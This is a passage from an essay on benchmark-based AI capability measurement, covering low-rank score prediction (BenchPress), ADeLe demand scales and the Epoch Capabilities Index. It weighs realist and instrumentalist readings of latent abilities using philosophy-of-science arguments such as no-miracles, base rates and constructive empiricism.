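An AI model's offset measures how far its known scores lie above or below average. Its coordinates on the two dimensions are u₁ and u₂, and the benchmark's are v₁ and v₂. A straight line on the logit scale becomes an S-shaped curve in percentages, so BenchPress has almost the same form as a multidimensional item response model, with whole benchmarks in place of questions. BenchPress gives each AI model three numbers (the offset, u₁ and u₂), because "rank 2" covers only the products u₁v₁ and u₂v₂. The test that favoured rank 2 used a different completion method with no separate offset.

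The u's and v's are all unknown and multiply each other, which makes them awkward to estimate together. Alternating least squares instead holds one set fixed while estimating the other. It starts with random coordinates for the benchmarks and uses ordinary regression to find the AI models' coordinates that best reproduce the known scores. It then fixes the AI models' coordinates, solves for the benchmarks' and repeats. A penalty on large values keeps an AI model with few known scores from getting extreme coordinates. BenchPress averages the results from ten random starts.

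### How accurate BenchPress is

To test it, Zeng and Papailiopoulos repeatedly hid half of each AI model's known scores. The table gives the median error on the hidden scores.

| Method | Median error (points) |
|---|---|
| Observational scaling laws, all gaps filled in first | 12.2 |
| Benchmark's average score | 10.0 |
| Benchmark's average, adjusted for the AI model's overall strength | 8.2 |
| Observational scaling laws, eight best-covered benchmarks | 5.9 |
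| GPT-5.5, names hidden | 4.7 |
| BenchPress | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.5, names shown | 3.5 |

BenchPress halved the error of the simplest baseline. Regressions between pairs of benchmarks or pairs of AI models did about as well, but they made no prediction for some cells. For the GPT-5.5 rows, the researchers gave GPT-5.5 scores from five similar AI models and asked it for an estimate. It did better than BenchPress only when the prompt named the AI models and benchmarks. GPT-5.5 may have learned their reputations, or even the hidden scores, from its training text.

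Half of the forecasts missed by more than the median of 4.6, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that a few missed by a lot. They also found that the forecasts put two AI models in the right order on a benchmark for 84% of all pairs, and for 92% of pairs whose true scores were at least five points apart.

The observational scaling laws of Ruan and colleagues were at a disadvantage in this comparison because they require every AI model to have scores on the same benchmarks. The matrix is three-quarters empty, so Zeng and Papailiopoulos first had to fill in missing scores with estimates. BenchPress can use all the scores an AI model has. Zeng and Papailiopoulos consider the scaling laws better suited to forecasting a much stronger AI model from weaker ones, when the matrix contains nothing comparable to it.

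BenchPress also worked on matrices from other sources. Its median error was 2.9 points on a matrix built from HELM, a public collection of evaluations, compared with 4.1 points for guessing each benchmark's median. On a matrix from Every Eval Ever, a community database, the corresponding errors were 2.9 and 7.0 points.

### Five benchmarks in place of 133

If a few scores determine the rest, developers could save money by running only a few benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos looked for the best ones by adding one benchmark at a time, each time choosing the one that most reduced the error. The first five were GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions), Codeforces (competitive programming), MMLU-Pro (a broad knowledge test) and ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles). Using these five scores for each AI model, where available, gave a median error of 3.93 points over the whole scorecard.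 Five cheaper benchmarks gave a median error of 4.55 points.

The figure of 3.93 understates the forecast error for two reasons. The researchers chose the five benchmarks using the same matrix on which they measured the error, and they counted the scores on those five benchmarks as predictions with zero error. These scores could make up as much as 16% of all scores, in which case the overall median would be roughly the 40th percentile of the errors on scores that BenchPress had to predict.

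A test on newer AI models is closer to real use. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested BenchPress on 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1, a window they chose before looking at any errors. For each model, they fitted BenchPress only to models released earlier, revealed a few of the new model's scores at random and predicted the rest. The median error was 9.20 points with one revealed score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

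Revealed scores again count as zero error, which matters most for the last figure. Some of these AI models had little more than 20 known scores, so revealing ten sets almost half of the errors to zero. The figure of 4.83 is less affected. It suggests that the two dimensions found in older AI models are still useful for somewhat newer ones, but it depends on the five revealed scores. Like the registered formulas of Ruan and colleagues, BenchPress can't predict how strong an AI model will be before anyone has tested it.

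### When BenchPress fails

The error varied about fortyfold between AI models. To find out why, Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed parts of the data and measured how much worse the forecasts became. Errors rose when they removed the AI models with scores most similar to the target's, or the benchmarks most strongly correlated with the target benchmark. Errors also rose when the AI model or the benchmark had fewer scores, and when the other AI models in the matrix were much older than the target. Forecasts were worse for weak AI models than for strong ones, and worse for benchmarks with widely spread scores.

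Removing all benchmarks in the target's own category made no detectable difference to BenchPress's forecasting accuracy. For example, BenchPress seems to forecast a maths score about as well without other maths scores. This is consistent with a general dimension shared by all the benchmarks, although the test could have missed a real difference.

BenchPress fails most clearly on an AI model with an unusual profile and no close neighbour in the matrix, because it can use only the common pattern, which leaves out what is unusual about that model. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also have not tested it on specialized fields such as speech and robotics. They built a second predictor that estimates the likely error of each forecast. For the 20% of forecasts it rated most reliable, the median error was only 1.8 points.

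Some of the remaining error comes from using scores alone. Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, also use the text of AI models' past answers. They measure how similarly pairs of AI models respond to similar questions, place them in a low-dimensional space where similar ones lie close together, and predict scores from those positions. Averaging these predictions with those from low-rank matrix completion cut the mean error from 9.6 points to 6.9 on tasks from Every Eval Ever. On tasks from HELM, with all 93 AI models included, the error fell only from 10.5 to 10.0.

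The positions in this space forecast scores, so they are capability dimensions in the broad sense. However, Helm and colleagues compute them without checking whether any answer is correct. Two AI models can be close together because they have similar abilities, a similar style or similar training data.

### Abilities defined in advance

All the methods so far, except the table of skills, derive their dimensions from the data, and researchers have to interpret them afterwards. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) defines the dimensions first. Its system, ADeLe (for "annotated demand levels"), has 18 scales that run from 0 to 5 and above. Eleven describe cognitive demands such as logical reasoning, and five describe areas of knowledge. The other two are atypicality (how unlikely the question is to have appeared elsewhere)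 and volume (how long the task takes). A nineteenth rating records how hard the answer is to guess.

Each scale has a written rubric with examples for every level. For example, a question about where a character will look for an object moved while she was away might rate 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Agreement between its ratings and the consensus of five human raters averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement.

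An AI model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it has a 50% chance of success. To estimate it, Zhou and colleagues take the questions on which no other demand is higher than the one being measured, plot the success rate at each level and fit an S-shaped curve. For Llama-3.1-405B, the curve for natural-science knowledge crosses 50% at level 4.3. Adding more level-5 questions would lower the model's average score but leave its ability estimate at 4.3. The estimate also doesn't depend on which other AI models researchers have tested, whereas components and factors can change when researchers add a new group of AI models to the data.

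Zhou and colleagues use an AI model's profile of 18 abilities to explain its successes and failures. If a model has level 2 in some ability and a question demands level 4, the model will probably fail. For their main forecasts, they instead train a random forest (a standard machine-learning method that combines many decision trees) for each model to predict success directly from a question's 19 ratings, without using the profile.

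The predictions covered 15 AI models. The average AUC was 0.84 when the hidden questions came from the same tasks as the training questions, 0.81 when entire tasks were held out, and 0.75 when entire benchmarks were held out. Two alternative methods made predictions from the question text, one using word embeddings and the other a fine-tuned Llama model. They reached 0.74 and 0.79 on held-out tasks and fell much further behind on held-out benchmarks. The main method's predicted probabilities were, on average, typically within 4 percentage points of the actual success rate, even on held-out benchmarks.

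The drop from 0.84 to 0.75 was largest for reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Zhou and colleagues suspect that their questions include too few examples of some combinations of demands and too few very hard items. They expect broader coverage to raise accuracy on new benchmarks to the level on familiar ones, but have not yet shown this.

These results are good evidence that the ratings capture much of what makes questions hard for AI models, including on unfamiliar material, but weaker evidence that there are 18 separate abilities. Forecasts that used only six of the ratings were nearly as accurate, and some ratings, such as guessability, describe the format of the question rather than anything the AI model can do. A random forest can also combine the ratings in any way that improves its forecasts, whether or not that amounts to comparing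 a question's demands with an AI model's abilities.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), by contrast, gives each AI model a single number. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes it, building on the framework of Ho and colleagues. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index uses the two-parameter equation with benchmarks in place of questions and each benchmark's slope in place of each question's discrimination.

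Scores on two equally difficult benchmarks can rise at different rates as an AI model's index increases. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. An AI model with an index of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. At 150, the expected scores are 59% and 72%. An AI model's index can therefore be used to forecast its score on any benchmark on the scale, including ones it has not been tested on.

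Epoch AI fits the equation with a Bayesian method that produces a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope. An AI model's published index is the average of the plausible values for its capability. The method uses only benchmark scores, not release dates or training compute. To qualify, an AI model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because it is hard to tell from scores near 0% or 100% how far the model's capability is above or below a benchmark's difficulty.

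A new benchmark has no estimated difficulty or slope until some AI models have taken it, and early estimates can be poor. Ho and colleagues think their framework overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which almost every AI model scores close to zero. The choice of benchmarks also affects the index. They point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence without adding any information.

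A single capability score doesn't show how models' strengths differ across domains. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on a visual one, and a separate analysis of nearly the same data found a second component with a similar pattern. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* presents versions of the index for particular subjects. These keep the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes fixed and re-estimate only the AI models' capabilities.

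### Why the index has an arbitrary unit

As with the original scale of Ho and colleagues, the data can't determine the zero point or the unit. Epoch AI fixes both during fitting by requiring the difficulties to sum to zero and the slopes to multiply to one. It then stretches and shifts the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an index of 130 and GPT-5 has 150. One point is therefore a twentieth of the gap between those two models, and an index of 150 doesn't mean 50% more capability than 100.

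Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, meaning that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it. This linearity comes from the choice of equation. Suppose we replace each index value with a number that equals 1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and doubles with every 10 points. GPT-5, which is 20 points higher, is then at 4. If we convert the difficulties in the same way and rewrite the equation to use ratios instead of differences, every forecast stays the same. Benchmark results therefore can't establish whether it is right to describe GPT-5 as 20 points ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet or as four times as capable.

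Capability estimates can be easier to interpret when they are linked to something outside the benchmarks. The evaluation organisation METR measures an AI model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between their capability estimates and the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models with METR data. The line accounted for 85% of the variance among the other 40%. Individual benchmarks accounted for a median of 62%, although FrontierMath reached 97% on only about ten models. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon.

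## The realist case: latent abilities as the best explanation of successful forecasts

A few capability dimensions can forecast many scores that researchers did not use to compute them. Realists think this success needs explaining, and that the best explanation is that AI models have a few abilities that affect many of their results.

1. A few capability dimensions forecast results on tasks, and for AI models, outside the data used to find them.
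2. If AI models had a few latent abilities that cause their results on many tasks, such forecasts would probably succeed.
3. If AI models had no such abilities, such forecasts would probably fail.
4. So AI models probably have a few latent abilities.

Premise 1 is well supported for new AI models but less so for new tasks, since most of the methods need some results on a task before they can forecast others. Premise 2 is plausible if the tasks draw on the abilities and the scores are not too noisy. Instrumentalists mostly attack premise 3, because something other than abilities might make scores predictable.

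### Miracles, explanations and common causes

The argument is a small-scale version of the best-known argument for scientific realism. *The 'Miracle Argument' For Scientific Realism* traces it to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who remarked in 1975 that without realism the success of science would be a miracle. *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy* (Magnus and Callender, 2004) gives the example of quantum electrodynamics, which predicts the electron's magnetic moment to better than one part in a billion. It is hard to believe that a theory could do this without being at least roughly true. Forecasts of benchmark scores are far less precise (BenchPress only halved the error of guessing each benchmark's average), so there is much less of a coincidence to explain.

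In 1965 Gilbert Harman named this kind of reasoning "inference to the best explanation". We accept a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence better than its rivals. A doctor reasons this way when inferring measles from a rash, a fever and a local outbreak. Peter Lipton, who wrote a standard book on the subject, distinguished the likeliest explanation from the loveliest, the one that would give us the most understanding if it were true, and he thought loveliness was a guide to likeliness. A single general ability would be a lovely explanation of correlated scores, since one cause would account for dozens of results. But a less lovely explanation that combines model size, shared training data and similar test formats could still be likelier.

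Hans Reichenbach's common cause principle, from 1956, gives a more specific reason to look for an underlying cause of the scores. According to the principle, if two things are correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause, and the correlation disappears once we hold that cause fixed. Suppose half of a group of AI models are strong and half are weak. The strong ones solve each of two tasks 80% of the time and the weak ones 20%, and within each half the results on the two tasks are independent. Over the whole group, the models solve each task half the time, so without a correlation they would solve both 25% of the time. Instead they solve both 34% of the time, and a model that has solved one task has a 68% chance of solving the other. Among the strong models alone, the chance is 80% whether or not the model solved the other task.

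A common cause of this kind would explain both why scores correlate and why some forecast the rest. But the principle doesn't identify the cause. "Strong" in the example could mean that a model has a general ability, or only that its developer trained it with a lot of compute. The principle also doesn't guarantee that there are only a few causes.

Charles Spearman held that any sufficiently varied set of mental tests measures the same general factor, a principle he called the "indifference of the indicator". Mercury and gas thermometers agree closely because both respond to temperature, and their agreement is a reason to think that temperature is more than a by-product of how one instrument works. Realism about AI capabilities makes a further prediction of this kind that researchers can check. If a capability dimension is a real ability, two varied sets of benchmarks with no tests in common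 should rank AI models in nearly the same order.

### What latent variable models take for granted

Borsboom and colleagues think latent variable models are hard to justify without realism. They argue that if a latent variable were only a weighted sum of scores, a test made of questions a and b would have a different latent variable from a test made of b and c, so nobody could even state the hypothesis that all three questions measure the same thing. Comparing the abilities of people who answered different questions, as adaptive tests do, would also make little sense. The Epoch Capabilities Index makes this kind of comparison when it ranks two AI models that were tested on different benchmarks.

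Borsboom and colleagues also argue that a ranking can be wrong only if there is a true ranking. A psychometrician who ranks John above Jane in intelligence allows that the ranking may be wrong, and the theory can even give the probability of such a mistake. They say Bayesian methods make the same commitment, because these methods start by spreading a total probability of 1 over the possible values of a parameter, which amounts to being certain that the parameter has a value. Epoch AI spreads probability in this way over the possible values of each AI model's capability.

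Borsboom and colleagues also distinguish reflective models from formative ones. In a reflective model, differences in the latent variable cause differences in the scores. Dominant people, for example, agree with statements such as "I try to control others" because they are dominant. In a formative model, the scores make up the variable. For example, a pay rise raises a person's socioeconomic status, not the other way round. Factor models and item response models are reflective, and a realist reading suits them. Principal components are formative, so this part of the argument doesn't apply to the forecasts of Ruan and colleagues, who compute their three dimensions directly from benchmark scores.

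Even for reflective models, this argument is about what researchers assume, and their assumption could be false. Borsboom and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only that realism is the natural interpretation of these methods, and that someone might find another. Evidence that AI models have latent abilities therefore has to come from the forecasts.

### Why forecasts count for more than fit

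Data with no abilities behind them can fit a latent variable model perfectly. Borsboom and colleagues cite a 1978 demonstration by Wood, in which people's coin tosses were scored as answers to test questions and fit the Rasch model perfectly. But a person's past tosses don't help predict their next ones, so a forecasting test would have shown that no ability was behind the results.

Philosophers still disagree about whether predicting data supports a theory more than being built to fit the data. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), John Stuart Mill thought successful predictions were well suited to impressing "the ignorant vulgar" but should carry no special weight with scientists. John Maynard Keynes thought theories with successful predictions are often better supported only because the people who proposed them had independent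 reasons for doing so.

The philosopher of science John Worrall defends a version of the distinction in which it doesn't matter whether the evidence was known before the theory was proposed. *Theory-Confirmation and History* (Worrall, 2006) uses the wave theory of light as an example. The general theory doesn't specify the wavelength of light from a sodium lamp. A physicist can pass the light through two slits, measure the spacing of the bright and dark fringes, and calculate the wavelength. The fringes support the specific theory that sodium light is a wave of that length, but only for someone who already accepts that light is a wave. If the same wavelength correctly predicts the pattern from a single slit, the result supports the wave theory itself.

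Worrall contrasts this with a creationist who says God put fossil-like patterns in the rocks when creating the world. The fossil record then fits creationism perfectly but gives nobody a reason to become a creationist.

Fitting a low-dimensional capability model requires setting many values, including the difficulty and slope of every benchmark and the position of every AI model. On Worrall's account, the scores used to set these values support them only for someone who already thinks that a few abilities lie behind the scores. Support for that general claim has to come from scores that weren't needed to set the values. Registering forecasts in advance, as Ruan and colleagues did, is one way to prove that later scores weren't needed, but their timing makes no difference in itself.

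Worrall also thinks long-known facts can support a theory if they follow naturally from its central idea. For example, planets sometimes appear to move backwards across the sky. Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy needed specially adjusted extra circles to reproduce this. In Copernicus's system, it happens whenever the Earth overtakes another planet, or is overtaken by one, as they orbit the Sun.

The hypothesis of a single general ability has consequences like this too. If the ability helps on every benchmark, all the correlations between benchmarks should be positive, as Zhu found they were. There is also a stricter consequence, which Spearman worked out. In a one-factor model, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. For any four benchmarks, therefore,

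r₁₂ × r₃₄ = r₁₃ × r₂₄

where r₁₂ is the correlation between benchmarks 1 and 2, and so on. With loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, for instance, both sides come to about 0.30. The equation holds whatever the loadings are, so nobody can make it come true by adjusting them. But other hypotheses can also produce positive correlations, and any hypothesis that implies the same pattern of correlations gets the same support from it.

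Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, give a different reason for preferring prediction. They suggest that building a theory around known data is a bad method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. In their example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, two scientists have the same data. Penny builds her theory from some of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers from all of it. If we know nothing else about the theories, Penny's success is evidence that she didn't overfit, and we should expect her theory to predict better than Annie's.

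If we can inspect both theories, however, we can check for overfitting directly. Hitchcock and Sober use a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which estimates a model's predictive accuracy as

log(probability of the data under the best-fitting version) − k

where k is the number of adjustable parameters. In the score matrix of Zeng and Papailiopoulos, an extra dimension, with its 217 additional numbers, would improve Akaike's score only if it raised the logarithm of the probability by more than about 217. Once we have computed such scores for Penny's and Annie's theories, it no longer matters who predicted what.

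Akaike's score estimates how well a model will predict, and a model can predict well without being true. An instrumentalist can therefore accept everything Hitchcock and Sober say about Penny and Annie. Their account explains why a held-out test is better than a close fit, but a realist needs something like Worrall's account to infer latent abilities from good forecasts.

### Which forecasts are novel

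Some held-out scores are more demanding tests than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a standard, proposed by Alai in 2014, under which a result is novel for a theory if constructing the theory did not require it, it was improbable beforehand, and it differs in kind from the data used to build the theory. The last two conditions are matters of degree.

The R² that Ho and colleagues report measures fit, so it does not count as novel by this standard. The hidden scores in the BenchPress tests come closer to meeting it, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos did not use them to compute the AI models' coordinates. However, they did use hidden scores to choose the number of dimensions, and the hidden scores come from the same table as the known ones and are much the same kind of data.

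Ruan and colleagues' registered forecasts are more clearly novel, since the 20 AI models appeared after the formulas. But the tasks were old and each already had its own fitted weights, so the results don't show that an unfamiliar task will depend on the same three dimensions.

Ho and colleagues use capability estimates to forecast METR's time horizons, which comes closer to predicting a different kind of data. But time horizons are still test results, so they differ less from benchmark scores than, say, a measurement inside the network would.

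Whether a result was improbable beforehand depends on the alternatives. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if a false hypothesis would probably fail it. Ruan and colleagues' comparison with training compute was a fairly severe test of the idea that benchmark scores carry useful information beyond compute, but not of the idea that latent abilities exist, because a method that uses the same scores without assuming any abilities might also have passed.

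### The base-rate objection

Suppose a successful forecast would be likely if AI models had a few latent abilities and unlikely if they didn't. The abilities could still be improbable. Colin Howson made this objection to the no-miracles argument in 2000, and Magnus and Callender develop it with a medical example. A test detects every case of a disease but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. If 1 person in 1,000 has the disease, about 51 in 1,000 will test positive and only one of them will be ill, so someone who tests positive has about a 2% chance of having the disease. Many people guess 95% because they ignore the base rate, which is how common the disease is.

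Suppose that one in ten hypotheses positing a few latent abilities is true, and that 90% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones forecast well. Of 100 such hypotheses, 9 of the 10 true ones and 18 of the 90 false ones forecast well. Since 9 of these 27 are true, forecasting well raises the probability that a hypothesis is true from 10% to 33%, which is a large gain but not enough to justify belief.

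These figures are only illustrative. The table shows how the result changes with the starting probability and with how often false hypotheses produce good forecasts, while the rate for true hypotheses stays at 90%.

| Starting probability | False ones succeed 5% of the time | 20% of the time | 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67% | 33% | 17% |
| 30% | 89% | 66% | 44% |
| 50% | 95% | 82% | 64% |

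With the 20% figure, the starting probability must exceed about 18% for one success to make the abilities more likely than not. A second success would raise the probability from 33% to 69%, but only if it were independent of the first. Forecasts for similar AI models on similar benchmarks aren't independent, since whatever makes a false hypothesis succeed once will probably help it again.

People can easily assume a high base rate without noticing. In one version of the argument that Magnus and Callender reconstruct, a theory has a 90% chance of success overall, 95% if it is true and 5% if it is false. These figures imply that a successful theory has a 99.7% chance of being true, but they are consistent only if the theory had a 94% chance of being true before anyone considered its success.

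Magnus and Callender conclude that the realist's no-miracles argument is either unnecessary or circular. We don't need it if we have an independent way of knowing how many current theories are true. Without one, the realist has to assume that a good share of them are true, which is the point in dispute. Looking only at the theories scientists hold doesn't help, because scientists chose them partly for their success. Similarly, researchers who build forecasting systems for AI models tend to publish the versions that work, so a survey of published systems would find a high success rate whether or not latent abilities exist.

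### How realists can reply

One reply, given in *The ‘No Miracles Argument’ Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy* (2019), is that the no-miracles argument defends realism only about well-established theories, so the base rate among current theories in general is irrelevant. This reply helps little with low-dimensional capability models, because hardly any are old enough to count as well established. The formulas of Ruan and colleagues, for example, date from 2024.

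Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, objects that the charge of fallacy assumes theories are drawn at random from a population, which they are not. Researchers didn't choose the latent-ability hypothesis at random either. They adopted it because scores correlate and because similar models have a long history in psychology. Those are reasons to give the hypothesis a starting probability above 10%. However, a realist who uses the correlations to set the starting probability can't count them again as evidence, and the forecasts work largely because of the same correlations.

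A realist can also drop the probabilities and present the argument purely as an inference to the best explanation. Dyck (2023), in *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy*, thinks a purely probabilistic version has poor prospects and considers whether the explanatory version would serve realists better. Magnus and Callender doubt it would. Anti-realists typically deny that inference to the best explanation is reliable for unobservable things, so the argument will persuade only people who already trust that method.

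A more promising reply uses Magnus and Callender's own distinction between "wholesale" and "retail" arguments. They criticize wholesale arguments, which aim to show that the theories of mature science are true in general. They don't object to retail arguments about particular things such as atoms or neutrinos, for which scientists can often work out the relevant base rates or find evidence that doesn't depend on them. For example, doctors can look under a microscope for the germ that causes a disease. Whether AI models have latent abilities is a retail question. Researchers can look for the same dimensions in other benchmarks, change a model's training and see which scores move together, or examine the computations inside the network. The case for latent abilities therefore doesn't have to rest on forecasts alone.

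Realists can also defend a weaker thesis, selective realism, which holds that only the parts of a theory that produced its novel predictions deserve belief. Many successful theories turned out to be false, including the theory that heat is a fluid called caloric, but selective realists argue that the parts that produced the novel predictions often survived in later science.

Applied to capability models, this rule removes the zero and unit of the scale and the names of the dimensions, because the forecasts don't depend on them. Different sets of skills can produce identical forecasts, so the forecasts also don't favour "reasoning" and "knowledge" over some mixture of the two. The rule leaves the claim that a few numbers per AI model are enough for many tasks, and the approximate order of AI models along a general dimension.

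Selective realism also faces difficulties, because even a striking predictive success may not show which assumptions deserve the credit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists false assumptions that led to novel predictions. Some of them were used by Adams and Leverrier to predict the planet Neptune, even though Worrall treats its discovery as a model case of prediction supporting a general theory. Ruan and colleagues' subtraction formula raises the same worry because it gives a large weight to a pronoun test, which contributes to the forecasts but does not show how AI models subtract.

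### Grades of realism

Realists about capability dimensions can therefore make stronger or weaker claims. The table lists five positions and the kind of finding that would count against each.

| Position | What its holder believes | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical realism | Some part of the capability model is true, but we don't know which | Forecasts fail for new AI models and tasks |
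| Structural realism | AI models differ in a few underlying respects, related to their scores roughly as the equations describe; what these respects are is unknown | Other varied benchmarks reveal different dimensions |
| Entity realism | At least one dimension corresponds to an ability that causes differences in results, even if the equations are idealized | Something that isn't an ability, such as size, explains the correlations |
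| Theory realism | The equations are approximately true, including the number and form of the abilities | A different set of equations does as well |
| Realism about causes within a model | The ability helps to produce each AI model's own answers | Training that changes one score leaves related scores unchanged |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes sceptical realism to Leconte. Worrall proposed structural realism to try to account for both the success of science and its history of discarded theories. Borsboom and colleagues distinguish entity realism from theory realism by noting that someone can believe electrons exist and still regard every theory about them as an idealization.

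Forecasts give theory realism little support, because quite different equations can lead to the same predictions. Borsboom and colleagues point out that a model with five continuous factors can imply the same averages, variances and correlations as a model with six distinct types of people. Forecasts that are weighted sums of known scores depend only on those quantities, so both models give the same forecasts. By the same reasoning, these forecasts could be the same whether AI models have three abilities to different degrees or fall into four distinct kinds.

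Someone could accept any of the other positions without being a realist about causes within an individual AI model. Latent variable models describe differences between test-takers. Borsboom and colleagues argue that such a model can support the statement that Einstein scored higher than John because he was more intelligent, but not the statement that intelligence produced Einstein's answers. A statistical model that fits a population may not fit any one of its members. We know that making a person taller has the same effect on what he can reach as replacing him with a taller person, but nobody has shown the equivalent for intelligence.

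Weinberger argued in 2015 that a latent variable can't be a cause unless it is a cause within individuals. Borsboom's reply, *What is causal about individual differences?*, credits this argument with spelling out the strong assumptions behind latent variable models. If Weinberger is right, comparisons between AI models won't be enough, and entity realists must also defend a claim about what happens inside each AI model. That claim may be easier to test for AI models than for people, because a developer can continue training a single AI model, test it at intervals and see whether its scores change together in the way that scores differ between AI models.

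## The instrumentalist case: useful compression without hidden abilities

Instrumentalists can accept every successful forecast described so far. They reject only the inference from "a few numbers per AI model predict many scores" to "AI models have a few abilities that cause those scores". Their reasons come from psychology, the philosophy of science and statistics, and a person can accept some without the others.

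### Shorthand for observations

In 1948 the psychologists Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl distinguished two kinds of theoretical term that their colleagues often confused. An intervening variable is only shorthand for a quantity that researchers calculate from observations. A hypothetical construct is an unobserved entity or process that would help explain the observations. A car's average speed is like an intervening variable, since it is only the distance divided by the time. A worn bearing that a mechanic infers from a noise in the wheel is like a hypothetical construct, since the mechanic could be wrong about the bearing even though the noise is real. The question is older than their paper, and *Deconstructing, reconstructing, preserving Paul E Meehl's legacy of construct validity* discusses how Jeremy Bentham and Hans Vaihinger influenced the debate over explaining human behaviour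 by "useful fictions".

A principal component is an intervening variable, so a forecaster can replace it with the benchmark scores it is calculated from. Suppose a component equals 0.6 times an AI model's maths score plus 0.8 times its coding score, and the log-odds of success on a new task are 5 times the component minus 3. Then the log-odds are also 3 times the maths score plus 4 times the coding score, minus 3. Both formulas give an AI model that scores 0.5 on both benchmarks a 62% chance of success. This substitution is why the task formulas that Ruan and colleagues published contain only benchmark scores.

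Ruan and colleagues define capabilities as functions of observed scores, which they say makes the analysis more robust. But in the same paper they hypothesize that results on benchmarks and other tasks derive from a small space of capabilities. This hypothesis treats capabilities as hypothetical constructs that give rise to the scores. An instrumentalist would keep the calculated components and drop the hypothesis, which would not change any published forecast.

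This argument is weaker against factor models and item response models, whose equations make the scores depend on an unobserved variable. An instrumentalist can still point out that researchers estimate that variable from the scores and use only the estimate in their forecasts.

Realists can reply that shorthand fails where people most need a forecast. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, imagine a test that correlates with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. A psychologist can use the test to predict sweating without knowing what it measures. But a counsellor usually has to predict behaviour in situations where nobody knows the test's correlations. For that, Cronbach and Meehl argue, the counsellor needs what psychologists have learned about anxiety in general. Similarly, a hospital that wants an AI model for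 a job no benchmark covers has no fitted weights for that job, so somebody has to judge which abilities the job requires.

Cronbach and Meehl also consider a proposal by the psychologists Spiker and McCandless to do without constructs and record only how strongly each test predicts other things. To keep the list manageable, researchers would treat two tests as one whenever they had the same properties. Cronbach and Meehl object that this gives accurate results only if the tests correlate so highly that neither reliably measures anything the other misses. Most AI benchmarks don't meet that condition. In Zhu's study, the average rank correlation was 0.79, so two typical benchmarks share only about 62% of the variance in their rankings.

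All this shows that people need general concepts to make some predictions, but that is not quite evidence that the concepts refer to anything real. Shang and colleagues also forecast answers to unseen questions from the questions' text, without naming any abilities, although their rankings of questions often failed to carry over to new scenarios. There is better evidence for realism in the fact that much the same three weighted sums help to forecast performance at unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian and solving maths problems step by step. Instrumentalists can describe this regularity without mentioning abilities, but their description doesn't explain it.

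### Accepting a theory without believing all of it

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argues that scientists can accept a theory about electrons and work with it while remaining agnostic about whether electrons exist, a position he calls constructive empiricism. He still takes the theory to be a claim about electrons that is either true or false, not shorthand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* (2008) quotes him as saying that "acceptance of a theory involves as belief only that it is empirically adequate". A theory is empirically adequate if everything it implies about observable things is true.

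Constructive empiricism can be applied to factor models and item response models of AI performance, as well as to components. A constructive empiricist can use a model with three latent skills, such as Sloth, and expect it to predict scores correctly even for AI models that nobody has tested yet. The success of those forecasts does not oblige them to believe that the skills exist.

Sober (2023), in *Realism, Empiricism, Instrumentalism*, uses the law of likelihood to explain why predictive success doesn't settle whether a theory is true. According to this law, an observation favours one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first. Good forecasts are much more probable if a theory is true than if it is false, which makes the no-miracles argument look strong when those are the two hypotheses compared. Constructive empiricists, however, hold that we should believe only that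 the theory is empirically adequate, not that it is false. The forecasts don't favour truth over empirical adequacy, because an empirically adequate theory would forecast just as well as a true one.

Some invented numbers show how much this concedes to the realist.

| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of good forecasts | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models have the latent abilities | 30% | 90% | 49% |
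| They don't, but their scores behave as if they did | 20% | 90% | 33% |
| Neither | 50% | 20% | 18% |

Good forecasts give some reason to believe in latent abilities, raising their probability from 30% to 49%. However, they raise the probability of the "as if" hypothesis by the same factor, so the odds stay at three to two in favor of latent abilities, and further forecasts of the same kind won't change them. The belief that scores will keep following the same pattern is much safer, at 82%, because it is correct under both hypotheses.

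Realists can reply that constructive empiricists also go beyond the evidence when they call a capability model empirically adequate, because that claim covers the scores of AI models that don't exist yet. If evidence can support beliefs about unobserved scores, it isn't obvious why it can't support beliefs about unobserved abilities.

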